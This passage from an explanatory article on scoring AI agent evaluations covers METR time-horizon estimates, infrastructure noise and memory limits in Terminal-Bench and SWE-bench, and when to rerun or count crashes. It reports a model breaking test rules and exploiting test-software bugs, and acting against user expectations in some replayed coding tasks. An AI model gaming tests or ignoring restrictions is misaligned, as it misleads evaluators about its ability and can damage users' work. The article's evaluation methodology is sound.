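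A horizon also exaggerates differences in success rate. Suppose that near the 50% mark, the success rate falls by ten percentage points each time task length doubles. If a scoring change raises the success rate by 30 points on all these tasks, the curve crosses 50% three doublings later, at eight times the original length. The increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is between four and five doublings.

The standard rule's interval of 5 to 40 hours is much narrower than the interval from discarding rule-breaking runs, partly because the rule counts every such run as a failure. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and runs, so they reflect the role of chance in which tasks and runs it used, but not the uncertainty about whether a rule-breaking run should count as a failure.

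Missing data also affects the estimates of human time. METR bases a task's human time on successful attempts, so the average leaves out people who work for many hours and fail. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress barely changed, because the correction raised the horizons of both older and newer models.

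METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable grounds for a provisional judgment but weaker than a direct measurement, because rule-breaking could also have raised the other scores, and a judgment based on a trend can miss a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

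The problem affects more than one model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Memory limits that change the score

Faulty test machinery can spoil a run even when the model follows every rule. The Princeton team introduced tool faults on purpose to measure how well agents cope with them, but many faults are accidental. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

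Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the computer's memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench recommends how much each task should get. Anthropic's software had guaranteed exactly that amount and shut down any container that used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run that was going well. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed such spikes.

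Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same harness and tasks. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic gives the main results.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

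Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. Anthropic reports that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution. The scores alone can't establish this, so the claim depends on Anthropic's inspection of the runs. The published figures are consistent with a gain of about two points in this range, which would mean that about half of the runs that no longer crashed succeeded, but a gain of that size could also be noise.

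Beyond that point, the extra resources changed the test. Infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than two points of the gain would have come from runs that had not crashed before. With more memory, an agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the calculation from scratch and stayed within the limit.

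The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Time limits also affected scores in some configurations, though Anthropic published no figure. Its staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but they did not measure this formally.

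These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. More runs reduce this noise but don't remove the effect of a memory limit, which applies to every run in the same way. Anthropic therefore advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the test configurations are documented and match.

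### Rerunning, excluding or counting a crash

How to score a crash depends on its cause, which the evaluator can look up if the execution state includes it. The evaluator should repeat a run if the cause had nothing to do with the agent, such as a network failure or a fault in the host computer. The evaluator has to set the criteria for repeating runs in advance and apply them without looking at the score, or they may be tempted to find a technical excuse for every failure. If a model succeeds half the time and the evaluator repeats each failed run once, the score rises from 50% to 75%.

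Excluding a crashed run is acceptable if nobody can repeat it and the fault was equally likely to affect any task. Memory crashes rarely meet the second condition, because they happen mostly on tasks that need a lot of memory and with agents that use a lot. Excluding them would favour agents that waste memory, just as excluding rule-breaking runs favours a model that breaks rules on hard tasks.

A crash should count as a failure when the agent exceeded a resource limit that was a deliberate part of the task. The agent that filled its memory with unnecessary packages failed to solve the statistics problem within the available memory, even if it could have done so on a larger machine. But a limit that shuts down the container after a brief spike is a poor test of efficiency. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit separately, with enough room between them to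 absorb spikes but not enough to raise the score noticeably. On Terminal-Bench, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition.

### Measuring ability and predicting performance in use

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should treat rule-breaking runs and accidental crashes as missing results, and try to obtain those results. But if they want to know how a product will perform, they should count many of the same events as results, because customers will experience them too.

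| Event | To measure ability | To predict performance in use |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks a rule | Close the loophole and rerun, or report the range | Count as a failure and report the rate separately |
| The test computer fails | Rerun | Include such failures at the rate expected in use |
| The agent exceeds its memory | Rerun with more memory | Count as a failure if the product has the same limit |
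| The agent runs out of time | Extend the limit | Count as a failure if users would not wait longer |

In the example of 100 runs, 40% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the model completes a task as its user asked, if the test resembles real use. It is only a lower limit on the model's ability. A report on a product should also list the 30 rule-breaking runs separately, because an agent that ignores a restriction may do damage that an agent that gives up does not.

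In a test of dangerous abilities, counting rule-breaking as failure can also make a capable model look safer than it is. Exploiting a bug in the test software may require hacking skill, and an evaluator who records only a failed software task loses the evidence of that skill.

The rate of rule-breaking in a test does not directly predict the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that in about 0.25% of them, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That figure covers a different set of behaviours from METR's, and a test with exploitable bugs offers opportunities to break rules that an ordinary coding job may lack.

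Horizons show a similar gap between tests and use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success, estimated from a separate index of AI capabilities, with figures from real work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the METR-style horizons were inferred indirectly and real work is messier than benchmark tasks, the gap can't be attributed to scoring rules alone. Still, a company that used a test horizon to predict performance in real work could be far off. For its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic combines evaluations with monitoring of the agent in use and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users.
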